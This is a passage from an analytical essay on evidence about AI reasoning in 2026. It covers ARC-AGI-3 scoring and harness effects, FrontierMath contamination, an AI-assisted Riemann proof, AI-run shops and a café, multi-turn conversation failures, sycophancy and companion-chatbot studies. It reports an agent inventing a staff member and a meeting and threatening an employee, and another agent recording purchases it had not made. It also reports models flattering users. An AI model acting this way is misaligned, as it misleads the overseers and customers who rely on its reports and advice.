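The obvious precaution is to keep the problems secret. The ARC Prize Foundation, founded by François Chollet and Mike Knoop, uses puzzles it has never published for the official scores on its first two tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second.

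Keeping a test's puzzles secret does not stop a developer from training a model on similar ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how a developer can ask a model to invent puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions with a program, train the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeat this millions of times. The model has still never seen the secret puzzles, but it has seen something close to most of them. The foundation believes that this happened, intentionally or not. In the puzzle files, numbers stand for colours. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, given only the numbers, correctly wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, although the prompt didn't mention the colours or the name of the test.

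Secret problems therefore also have to differ in kind from the public ones. The foundation built its third test, ARC-AGI-3, on that principle.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small video games, 25 public and 110 private. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo command and the ability to click on a cell, and nothing moves until the player acts. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to experiment to work out the rules, guess the goal and then plan how to reach it. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine rules from the earlier ones.

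The designers left letters, numbers and recognisable pictures such as keys or flowers out of the games, so that knowledge of human culture would help as little as possible. The games rely only on basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and things that pursue goals. To check that two games differed, the designers asked whether one program could solve both and be less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. They also gave the private games different rules from the public ones and made them harder.

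To measure human performance, the foundation brought members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. It paid them at least $115, plus $5 for each game they finished. According to the paper, 486 participants made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. About ten people tried each game, once each, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level.

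The foundation describes the games as "100% solvable by humans", but this does not mean that most people can solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games, which are the easier ones. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only 2 out of 14 finished the hardest. Across all 25, players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent.

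### Scoring one level

A model's score depends on how many actions it uses compared with people. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who finished it by number of actions and uses the median count as the baseline, or the higher of the two middle counts if the number of people is even. Until April 2026, the baseline was the second-best player's count, which gave too much weight to one lucky run.

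If h is the baseline and a is the number of actions the model took, the score for the level is

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

The formula printed in the paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a score of 132 per cent. The score here uses the 115 per cent cap per level given in the paper's text and ARC Prize's current documentation.

If five people finish a level and the third-best takes 30 actions, then h = 30. A model that takes 45 actions scores (30/45)², or about 44 per cent. With 60 actions it would score 25 per cent, and with 20 it would reach the cap of 115 per cent. Only actions that affect the game count, so reasoning between moves does not lower the score, however long it takes.

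Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. A model that scored 100 per cent on the first four levels and 44 per cent on the fifth would get 81 per cent for the game. If it never finished the fifth, it would get 67 per cent. The final score is the average over all the games.

These rules make weak play look even weaker. A model that finished only the first level of every five-level game, taking three times as many actions as the baseline, would score (1/3)² × 1/15, or 0.7 per cent overall. In *momom2's shortform*, the online critic momom2 objects that squaring the ratio lowers scores for below-human play for no good reason, and that the foundation has set people's score at 100 per cent by definition. momom2 roughly estimates from the paper's graphs that the average participant would score between 40 and 80 per cent.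 This is a fair objection to the headline contrast between people and models, but it doesn't fully account for the gap in the first results, because even 40 per cent is far above what any leading model scored at the time.

### Six months of results

At launch in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 per cent. The table shows the scores of some of the models tested since then. A dash means no separate score with the developer's own harness is available.

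| Model | When | Standard harness | Developer's own harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.20% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | spring 2026 | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |

For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff used AI tools to compare 160 recorded games with the correct strategies, then checked the findings by hand. In the most common failure, the spring models noticed what a single action did but did not work out what it was for. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 saw within six moves that one key turned a container and another poured paint. It never concluded that it should copy the target picture by turning the container before pouring, and it scored zero. Eight of the 11 people who tried that game finished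 it.

The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated one new game as Breakout, a 1970s arcade game, and wasted its moves testing rules that did not apply. The games were similar only in appearance, which is strong evidence that the model misapplied what it had learned about Breakout.

In another game, Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while relying on the false theory that clicking teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but the model kept using that theory and got stuck. Of the ten people who tried the same game, two also got stuck after the first level and three never finished a level. Nobody has analysed the players' thinking in the same way, so it is unclear how many of them were also following a false theory.

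### What the two harnesses keep

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, gives two scores for the same model playing the same kind of game. Each score comes from a different harness, and the harnesses differ in what they keep from one move to the next.

The standard harness shows the model the current state of the game and the notes it chose to write for itself, but discards the rest of its reasoning from earlier moves. OpenAI's harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves, in a form that outsiders can't read. When the record gets too long, this harness compresses it instead of cutting it off.

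The choice of harness had a large effect at every reasoning setting. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent in OpenAI's harness, 34 points more than in the standard one at maximum effort. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* concludes that the harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. In the standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning (35.2 per cent) than with a little (17.5 per cent), possibly because a model without hidden reasoning does more of its working in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

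TNW also points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison in the standard harness is between Sol's 7.8 per cent and Astra's 62.7. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI had already raised Sol's score to 38.3 per cent in July by preserving its reasoning and compressing old material, so the roughly comparable rise in the other harness is from 38.3 to 99.9. On either comparison, the model itself improved a great deal in two months.

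Which score to use depends on the question. ARC Prize argues that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, and that a shared interface makes comparisons between companies fair. But Chollet has also accepted general-purpose settings that any customer can use, if they weren't designed for the test. That seems right for judging what current techniques can do, since those techniques include memory and a harness, and the human players kept their memories too. OpenAI's harness meets Chollet's condition, but some others do not. In tests before the launch, a harness that researchers at Duke University built around a few of the public games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97 per cent on a variant of one game and left it at 0 on another.

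### How Astra played, and what the organisers concluded

Astra invented a kind of shorthand for its notes. One plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. Another note records the turn number and the player's coordinates, what the player is carrying ("empty") and the direction the player is facing. Earlier models also took notes, but ARC Prize found Astra's unusually precise and compact. In a third set-up, Astra could run its own code. For one game it wrote a maze-solving program, then added programs for combat, for predicting the guards' patrols and for checking its predictions against what happened.

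In OpenAI's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The comparison includes only people who finished the level. On the other hand, ARC Prize paid people for finishing games and nothing extra for using fewer actions, so they had little reason to think before pressing a key. The 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, compared with about $13 for each game a person attempted.

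ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not call Astra AGI. It had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have a narrow format, their rules never involve chance, and each has a definite goal, even if the player has to discover it. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and 55 grid games are a small sample of those skills.

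Developers may also have trained their models on imitations of ARC-AGI-3, as the foundation thinks they did for the earlier tests. The report on Astra includes no information on this. The private games are deliberately different from the public ones, so such training should help less than before, but it could still teach a model to explore, keep notes and look for a hidden goal. If it did, the score would show that these skills carry over to new games of this kind, but would be weaker evidence about unfamiliar tasks in general.

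Other leading models soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 98, all in November 2026. It does not give the harness for each score, though GPT-6's 99.95 per cent must come from OpenAI's harness. Smaller models are still far behind. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 82 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 but under 3 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, and a DeepSeek model scored 78 and 6 per cent on the same tests. This gap is the clearest recent sign of a reasoning failure that people do not share to the same extent. These smaller models solve difficult printed puzzles but learn very little from a game they have to explore, which many untrained people can finish in under ten minutes.

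### FrontierMath

Mathematics tests long arguments that draw on a great deal of knowledge, which the games do not. FrontierMath, from Epoch AI, is a set of very hard problems with known answers. Epoch keeps nearly all of the problems private. The hardest group is called Tier 4.

When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports 13 per cent for GPT-5 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38 per cent for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98. The problem set changed slightly between the first and last of these scores, from 48 problems originally to 43 in the revised version of June 2026, according to the wiki systems-analysis.ru. Two of the 43 are public and don't count towards the main score, so 97.6 per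 cent corresponds to 40 out of 41.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 problems, with their solutions. Epoch held back the other 20. A model that had learned the answers in training should do better on the problems OpenAI had seen, but GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of those and 55 per cent of the ones held back. The difference is not statistically significant. On the easier tiers, the model solved 52 per cent of the shared problems and 42 per cent of the held-back ones, a difference that could also be chance. The comparison covers only GPT-5.4 Pro and not Astra, but Astra's score is so close to 100 per cent that it must have solved nearly all the held-back problems too.

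### The Riemann hypothesis

Open problems guard against recall better than secret ones, because nobody has a solution that could have leaked. AI systems solved many of them in 2026. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede list an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős that an AI system disproved in May, a solution in September to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, and hundreds of smaller results in October.

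The most famous came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for any number s greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The function equals zero at the negative even numbers and at infinitely many other points, and the hypothesis is that all those other points have a real part of 1/2. Their positions determine how far the number of primes below a given number can differ from a smooth estimate. The proof also covers a broader version of the hypothesis.

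Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Volunteers confirmed that the code compiled and that the theorem it proved was exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis. Several independently written checkers then accepted the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that all 175,187 modules passed Lean's own core checker.

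Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's point that people had named the Riemann hypothesis for decades as the result to watch for, rather than picking it afterwards because it had turned out to be easy for machines. Yudkowsky was answering the suspicion that AI systems only solve the open problems that happen to suit them, in which case a few famous problems among hundreds of results might mean little.

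Claude did not work alone, however. *Re: Riemann* (Borretti, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge had prepared for this problem since his student days. He had the idea of combining two very different methods that already worked together in a simpler setting, and he found the corresponding setting for the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is therefore excellent evidence that a model can carry a long and original argument through to the end, but weaker evidence that a model would have chosen that approach by itself.

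### What is left of the recall argument

The best models of 2026 have produced proofs that did not exist before, so they are not simply recalling existing proofs. They may still be recalling techniques and combining them in new ways, as mathematicians also do.

A narrower version of this argument may still hold. In April 2026, the *ARC-AGI-3* paper argued that reasoning models work well only where they have enough knowledge of the subject and developers have an exact way of checking answers, because reinforcement learning needs such checks. It argued that human reasoning does not depend on subject knowledge in the same way. The Riemann proof meets both conditions, since mathematicians have written a great deal about number theory and Lean can check every step. Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3 fits the argument less well, because the games were designed so that knowledge would be of little use.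 That success counts against the foundation's argument unless training on similar games supplied the missing knowledge.

Both kinds of problem also have a definite solution. A game ends when the player wins, even if the player has to discover what winning means, and a theorem has an exact statement. Much of what adults reason about is less clearly defined. Someone deciding how to answer the friend who cancelled dinner has to decide what a good outcome would be. They have no program to check the answer, and the friend's reaction may change what counts as good. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that AI has now overtaken people in perhaps the most difficult of all mental pursuits. That may be true of mathematics without telling us much about whether AI can handle the cancelled dinner, because the two problems are difficult for different reasons.

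Mathematics does involve other people when an argument has to be explained to them, and the Riemann proof was much less impressive as an explanation. De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should give people insight, which millions of lines of code do not. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The proof is still correct, but a human mathematician who had found it would expect to spend months explaining it to colleagues. The first step was to shorten it, and Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that within a week Anthropic had used Claude to cut the code from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

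## Deployed systems at work and in long conversations

Real-world use tests abilities that most experiments leave out. Somebody running a café has to keep deciding what to aim for, while a game or a theorem comes with a fixed goal. The work also goes on for weeks, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows. Customers and colleagues object to decisions, and some try to get more than they should.

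The main weakness of this evidence is that it rarely includes a control group. When an AI-run café loses money, there is no identical café with a human manager to compare it with, and many new cafés fail under human managers too. Operators also tend to change the model, software and instructions during a deployment. A deployment can show that a failure happens, but usually not how often it would recur or whether a person would have avoided it.

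### A shop in an office

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. For about a month the model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and answered customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon Labs' staff did the physical work for an hourly fee. In its prompt, Claudius was told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It kept notes because the shop's full history was too long for its input.

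Claudius was good at finding suppliers, such as one for Dutch chocolate milk, and it refused requests for dangerous items. But it lost money and made some fairly simple reasoning errors. The steepest loss came after an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube and others joined in. Claudius bought a large number of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid, because it quoted prices without checking its costs. It also passed up an easy profit when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru (a Scottish soft drink) that costs $15 online. Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind.

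Other losses came from poor social judgement. Customers talked Claudius into handing out discount codes, and it let other people use those codes to lower prices it had already quoted them. It also gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered Anthropic staff 25 per cent off when they made up 99 per cent of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and said it would end the codes, but within days it was offering them again.

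That relapse could be a failure of memory or of social judgement, since a shopkeeper might forget the new policy or remember it and still be unable to say no. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree, but also considers learning and memory substantial problems.

One episode is harder to classify because a person might forget or misremember a conversation, but Claudius also acted as if it were human, an error with hardly any human equivalent. On 31 March, it reported discussing restocking with Sarah, an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It then claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a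 red tie. When staff reminded it that it had no body, it sent a series of emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then recorded an invented meeting at which security had explained the episode as an April Fool's joke, and it went back to work. Anthropic does not know what caused this.

### Newer models and more paperwork

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which the company switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later to Sonnet 4.5. The business added a second machine in San Francisco and shops in New York and London. Money-losing weeks largely disappeared.

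The improvement wasn't due to the newer models alone. Claudius also got a customer database, a web browser, reminders, a way to collect payment before ordering, and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. Anthropic considers new procedures among the most effective changes; they required Claudius to look up prices and delivery dates before quoting them. Customers had also begun to tire of haggling. With so many changes at once, nobody can tell how much each one helped. This matters less for judging what current techniques can do as a whole, because better models, prompts and tools are all part of those techniques. Anthropic did not train a model specially for shopkeeping.

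A second AI agent, Seymour Cash, was a less successful addition. It acted as chief executive and had to approve financial decisions. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half. However, Cash approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so customers still got money out of the shop. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and had much the same weaknesses. Until staff changed the prompts, the two agents sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence".

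Claudius also remained easy to deceive. During a vote on what to call the chief executive, an employee claimed, without evidence, that their whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg". Claudius accepted this, and after some further confusion it announced that a member of staff named Mihir was now the actual head of the business. When somebody reported thefts from the refrigerator, it proposed sending the unidentified thieves a demand for payment. It then tried to give the person who had reported the thefts a job as a guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

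A human manager could have made some of the mistakes in the second phase. Both agents were ready to agree in advance on a price for 400 pounds of onions until a colleague told them about a 1958 US law against trading onion futures, which few shopkeepers have heard of. Most shopkeepers would have avoided another mistake, which was accepting a new boss without asking to see any votes.

Anthropic traces many of these problems to training for helpfulness, which led the models to do business like "a friend who just wants to be nice". The customers were an unusually hard test, since they worked for an AI company and many were deliberately trying to trick the system. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* also manipulated the machine in their newsroom into giving away all its stock.

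### A café and a real shop

*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, no longer thought that people could do much better at running the vending machine. It also describes a trial of a related agent, Vendo, which had to obtain supplies for a conference. About 25 *Fortune* journalists tried to break it. Vendo turned down a forged letter on hotel notepaper that named senior staff and called the request officially approved, which suggests some progress since the vote for "Big Dawg". It handled large numbers of requests less well, mainly because it failed to keep its records straight. Faced with dozens at once, it lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything in a rush the night before. Petersson said that the agents do best in simple businesses,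 and that cafés and shops are messier.

The company's café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona on Google's Gemini, opened in mid-April 2026 with a budget of $21,000. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that within about a month the café had sold $5,700 worth of food and drink and spent more than $16,000, partly on setup. Mona had arranged the electricity and internet, advertised for staff, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. It was worse at routine ordering. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered so late that the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees.

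Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blames the limited size of the model's input. Once an old order drops out of that input, Mona has no record of placing it. That would explain repeated orders, but not all of the odd ones. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches because fresh ones kept spoiling. A better memory would not have helped with either decision, because both were failures of practical reasoning about food and kitchens.

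The café did not recover quickly. In November, Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many of those days, running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

An agent named Luna, which runs on a version of Claude, received $100,000 and instructions to open a shop and make a profit. The shop, Andon Market in San Francisco, had a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, according to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*. By September the money was down to $60,000. A reporter from the news site SFGate, whose visit Slashdot summarises, found the shop empty on a sunny weekday afternoon and the stock mostly useless. Customers had to order from Luna by telephone even when a clerk was standing there. Luna heard "Olipop", a brand of soda, as "lollipop"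 and said that the shop didn't sell them. It also repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to pick it up, a mistake a new employee might make once. The clerk nevertheless called Luna a decent manager and praised its flexibility about time off.

In August 2026 Luna, an AI store manager, dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Months earlier it had written an attendance policy that called for a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days, but it then lost track of the policy. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training for months but took no contractual action. Andon Labs then told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company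 reviewed the decision and carried it out.

Losing the policy was a memory failure, and GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage in the ten-ability test. But Luna had already been giving warnings about the lateness, and a manager doesn't need a handbook to see that 17 late arrivals out of 23 is a problem, so excessive leniency seems to have played a part too. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that when Andon Labs replayed the situation with other models, the most advanced ones reached the same verdict and weaker ones hesitated more. This comparison between models is useful, but it included no human managers, so Petersson's view that a person would have acted much sooner is plausible but untested.

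Andon Labs also runs *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a contest in which AI systems come up with their own businesses and try to make as much profit as they can from real customers. Eight of the entries, including a same-day service for funeral programmes, had together made 11 sales and lost $1,142. Many people's first business ideas would do no better, and a new website may need more time than these had to attract customers. The contest does test whether a system can find something people want to buy, which the vending machine does not.

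These businesses are a poor guide to the average commercial ability of AI systems, because each has its own location, budget and model, and Andon Labs benefits from the publicity whether they succeed or fail. They are better evidence of how AI systems can fail. Models in 2026 could do many separate parts of a manager's job, such as hiring a barista or getting a permit, but they still had trouble remembering what they had already done and noticing when a plan made no sense in its physical setting.

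### Freelance projects

Larger samples of work give a better idea of how often models succeed. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), by Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken the freelancer more than about 11 hours. Each agent received the same brief and files as the freelancer, and human evaluators compared the two results to decide whether a reasonable client would have accepted the agent's work. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects.

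The rejected work often had faults that its maker could have noticed. Nearly half of it was of poor quality, over a third was incomplete, such as a video that stopped far too early, and some files were corrupt or would not open. A project could have several of these faults. A freelancer would normally open a file before sending it. The failures were therefore mainly in execution and checking, which belong with reasoning, although poor vision and unsuitable software probably contributed. The index provides almost no evidence about social judgement because the agents could not discuss the brief with a client.

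The comparison with people is also uneven because human freelancers had already completed every project in the collection. Their success rate is therefore 100 per cent by construction, and other freelancers given the same briefs might well have failed on some. The scores are from October 2025, before any of the leading models of 2026 existed, so they are weak evidence about what those models can do.

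### Tasks that arrive in pieces

People seldom explain everything they want in their first message. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues tested how well models handle this in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025). They took tasks normally given in one message, such as writing a short program or solving a word problem, and split the instructions into pieces. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per turn. The study covered fifteen models and more than 200,000 conversations.

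When the models received the instructions over several turns, their performance was on average 39 per cent lower than when they received the full instructions at once. As a control, the researchers put the same pieces into a single message, as a list, and the models did nearly as well as with the original wording. The loss therefore came from spreading the information over several turns, not from how the researchers had split it.

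The models' best attempts at each task got only moderately worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled. Laban and colleagues found that models often guessed at missing details and offered a complete answer too soon, then built on that answer even after later messages showed it was wrong. For example, a model might write a program for a list of numbers, learn that the list can also contain words, and patch the old program when it should have started again.

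The whole conversation was still in the model's input, so forgetting does not explain this failure. It was partly a failure of reasoning, because the model did not revise an assumption when the evidence changed, and partly one of social judgement. A good shop assistant who hears "I need a cake" asks when it is needed and for how many people. Training models to give a full and helpful answer to each message gives them less incentive to ask such questions.

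The simulated user may have made the problem look worse or better than it is with people, who might notice and correct a wrong assumption or get confused themselves. All the models were from 2025 or earlier, and later models that run software projects for hours must handle changing information better than these did. Still, a high score on ordinary tests, which use complete, well-written questions, does not show how a model will do when the question emerges gradually.

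### Agreeing too much

Claudius gave away tungsten cubes because it went along with what customers wanted. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model flatters users or agrees with them at the expense of accuracy or good advice. The best-known case in a product came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Users posted examples of the chatbot praising bad ideas and encouraging angry or impulsive decisions, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

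In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Automatic tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good, and OpenAI released the model even though some expert testers had felt that its manner was slightly off. The episode shows how feedback on single messages can train a model to please people in the moment, since users often like replies that agree with them.

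In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that the 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or harming someone. In experiments with about 1,600 participants, some received sycophantic replies about a personal conflict and others received replies that were more likely to disagree with them. Those who received sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated the replies higher and were more inclined to use the model again.

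This is clearly a failure of social judgement. A model can understand both sides of a quarrel and still give the answer that the user will enjoy. If a user asked a chatbot whether the friend who cancelled dinner had been lying, a sycophantic chatbot might say that she had and praise the user for noticing. The user would be pleased but might lose the friend. Cheng and colleagues' participants gave higher ratings to the replies that did them less good, so developers can't fix this just by collecting more of the same ratings.

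### Talking to a chatbot for weeks

Companion chatbots make this problem more serious, because some people talk to them every day. Most research on them relies on surveys of existing users, who may have started using a companion because they were lonely. Fang, Liu and colleagues avoided part of this difficulty in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a trial run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

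Participants who chose to spend more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and spent less time with other people. This held across conditions. The conditions themselves had smaller and more mixed effects. For example, people assigned to personal conversations became slightly lonelier than those assigned to open-ended ones, but tended to depend on the chatbot less.

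The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation but not how long people talked, so the link between heavy use and loneliness doesn't establish that heavy use made people lonelier. Loneliness may have caused the heavy use, or each may have made the other worse. Every participant used the chatbot, so the trial can't show whether four weeks with it were better or worse than four weeks without it. The chatbot was ChatGPT, a general assistant, so the results may not apply to companion products, which give the chatbot a lasting character and often present it as a friend or partner.

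The trial measured participants' wellbeing, not the quality of each reply, so its results can't link the bad outcomes to a particular failure by the model. If heavy use did make people lonelier, the main failure would be in social judgement over time. Each conversation could be kind and sensible even if the user ended the month lonelier. A good friend who got a call every night would eventually ask who else the caller had been seeing. To do the same, a chatbot would need to remember the earlier conversations, recognise the pattern and be willing to say something unwelcome.

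## Training experiments: which methods produce these abilities

When an AI-run café fails, it is hard to tell whether the model, the memory, the prompt or the business was at fault. In training experiments, researchers can separate such causes by changing one factor at a time. These experiments therefore give the most direct evidence on whether current methods could produce general and social competence if developers took them further.

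### What falling prediction loss measures

Pretraining makes a model better at predicting text, and developers measure the improvement by the model's loss on text kept out of training. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, so a lower loss means better predictions. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right token a one-in-four chance would have a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4.

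*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that the many methods of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from this one process. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the loss of the models OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, fits two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave to the right token rose by about 2 per cent a year before the change and 17 per cent a year after it.

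The acceleration may not last. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep line shows OpenAI catching up and should flatten. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the sample of test text was small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the score. He still thinks the acceleration is probably real. Even on gw's account, larger and better pretraining runs were still improving models in 2026, which counts against the idea that pretraining had stopped producing gains.

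However, the test text was OpenAI's own code. A model can get better at predicting code without getting better at predicting what a hurt friend will write next, so the acceleration is only weak evidence about social competence.

### What reinforcement learning adds

OpenAI's figures also show that much of a model's ability comes from later training. According to Mowshowitz, pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Over roughly the same period, models learned to reason before answering, and the total score on the ten-ability test rose from 27 for GPT-4 to 57 for GPT-5. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that reinforcement learning accounted for much of the difference.

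Pretraining loss does not capture gains from reinforcement learning. Developers measure it on the raw pretrained model, before reinforcement learning teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress this measure misses in open models. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, scores on a broad index of benchmarks still rose 52 per cent as fast as they did for the best open models overall (confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). So about half of the progress in these models came from something other than better prediction. The estimate was similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code or on web pages.

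More reinforcement learning has also tended to give better results. *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* reports that OpenAI found the same "more compute = better performance" trend while developing o3 as it had in pretraining. But the gains seem to be mainly in the skills that developers train for. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, except on one measure, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that reinforcement learning had not focused on working under these restrictions. If training can fail to speed up progress on a task so close to ordinary programming, it could easily fail to do so for social skill too.

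### Why tact is harder to score

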